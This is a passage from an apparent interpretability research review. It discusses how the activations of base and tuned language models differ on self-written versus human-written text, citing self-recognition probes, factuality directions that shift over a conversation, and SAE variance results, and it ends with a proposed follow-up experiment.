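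Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found a signal of authorship in a model's activations. They had Llama-3.1-8B summarise BBC articles and trained a linear classifier to distinguish its summaries from the BBC's own, using the average activation over each summary. Without the article in the context, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99. Ranking the summaries by how well the model predicted them gave 0.48, slightly below chance, so the activations contain information beyond how predictable the text is. But people wrote all the other summaries, so the classifier may detect machine-written text in general, not Llama's in particular.

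A direction can also reverse when the model has written none of the text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in the tuned Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations that Gemma had not taken part in, including one in which an assistant comes to describe itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the incorrect answers fell on the "factual" side, but the direction still worked for unrelated science questions.

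Lampinen and colleagues repeated one of the conversations with Gemma writing the replies and got a similar result. The content of a conversation, and the role it gives the model, can therefore change a representation no matter who wrote the replies. This experiment concerns factuality and has no base model, so it doesn't refute the claim about entropy and surprise, but it makes the missing comparison between Qwen's replies and web text more important.

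### Matched pairs compared only on web text

Comparing the base and tuned models on web text shows how post-training changed the way a model processes prose written by people. If the results for Llama-3.1-70B hold more widely, the two models are also most alike on web text, so high similarity there is weak evidence about the tuned model's representations while it answers a user. Public collections of conversations only partly solve this problem, because they capture the change from prose to dialogue but other models wrote the replies.

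The earlier SAE results suggest that such a rotation does not extend to most concept directions. In tuned Mistral-7B, the base SAE explained only about 11 points less variance on the model's own replies than on Pile text. If most concept directions had turned by 90 degrees, the drop should have been much larger. It may have been small because the curves for entropy and surprise account for little of the variance, or because the effect is weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model. The entropy advantage on self-written text was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion, but most studies of matched pairs use models with 9 billion or fewer.

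It is also unclear whether the directions that interest most researchers behave like these curves. To test this, Du and colleagues could repeat their comparison of truth directions on sentences from the tuned model's own replies, labeled as correct or incorrect. They would run both models on the same replies, with plain speaker labels instead of the template. Replies to the same prompts from another model of similar size would be the control. If the cosine similarity between the base and tuned directions fell only on the tuned model's own replies, even after matching the tokens for entropy, authorship would be the most likely cause.
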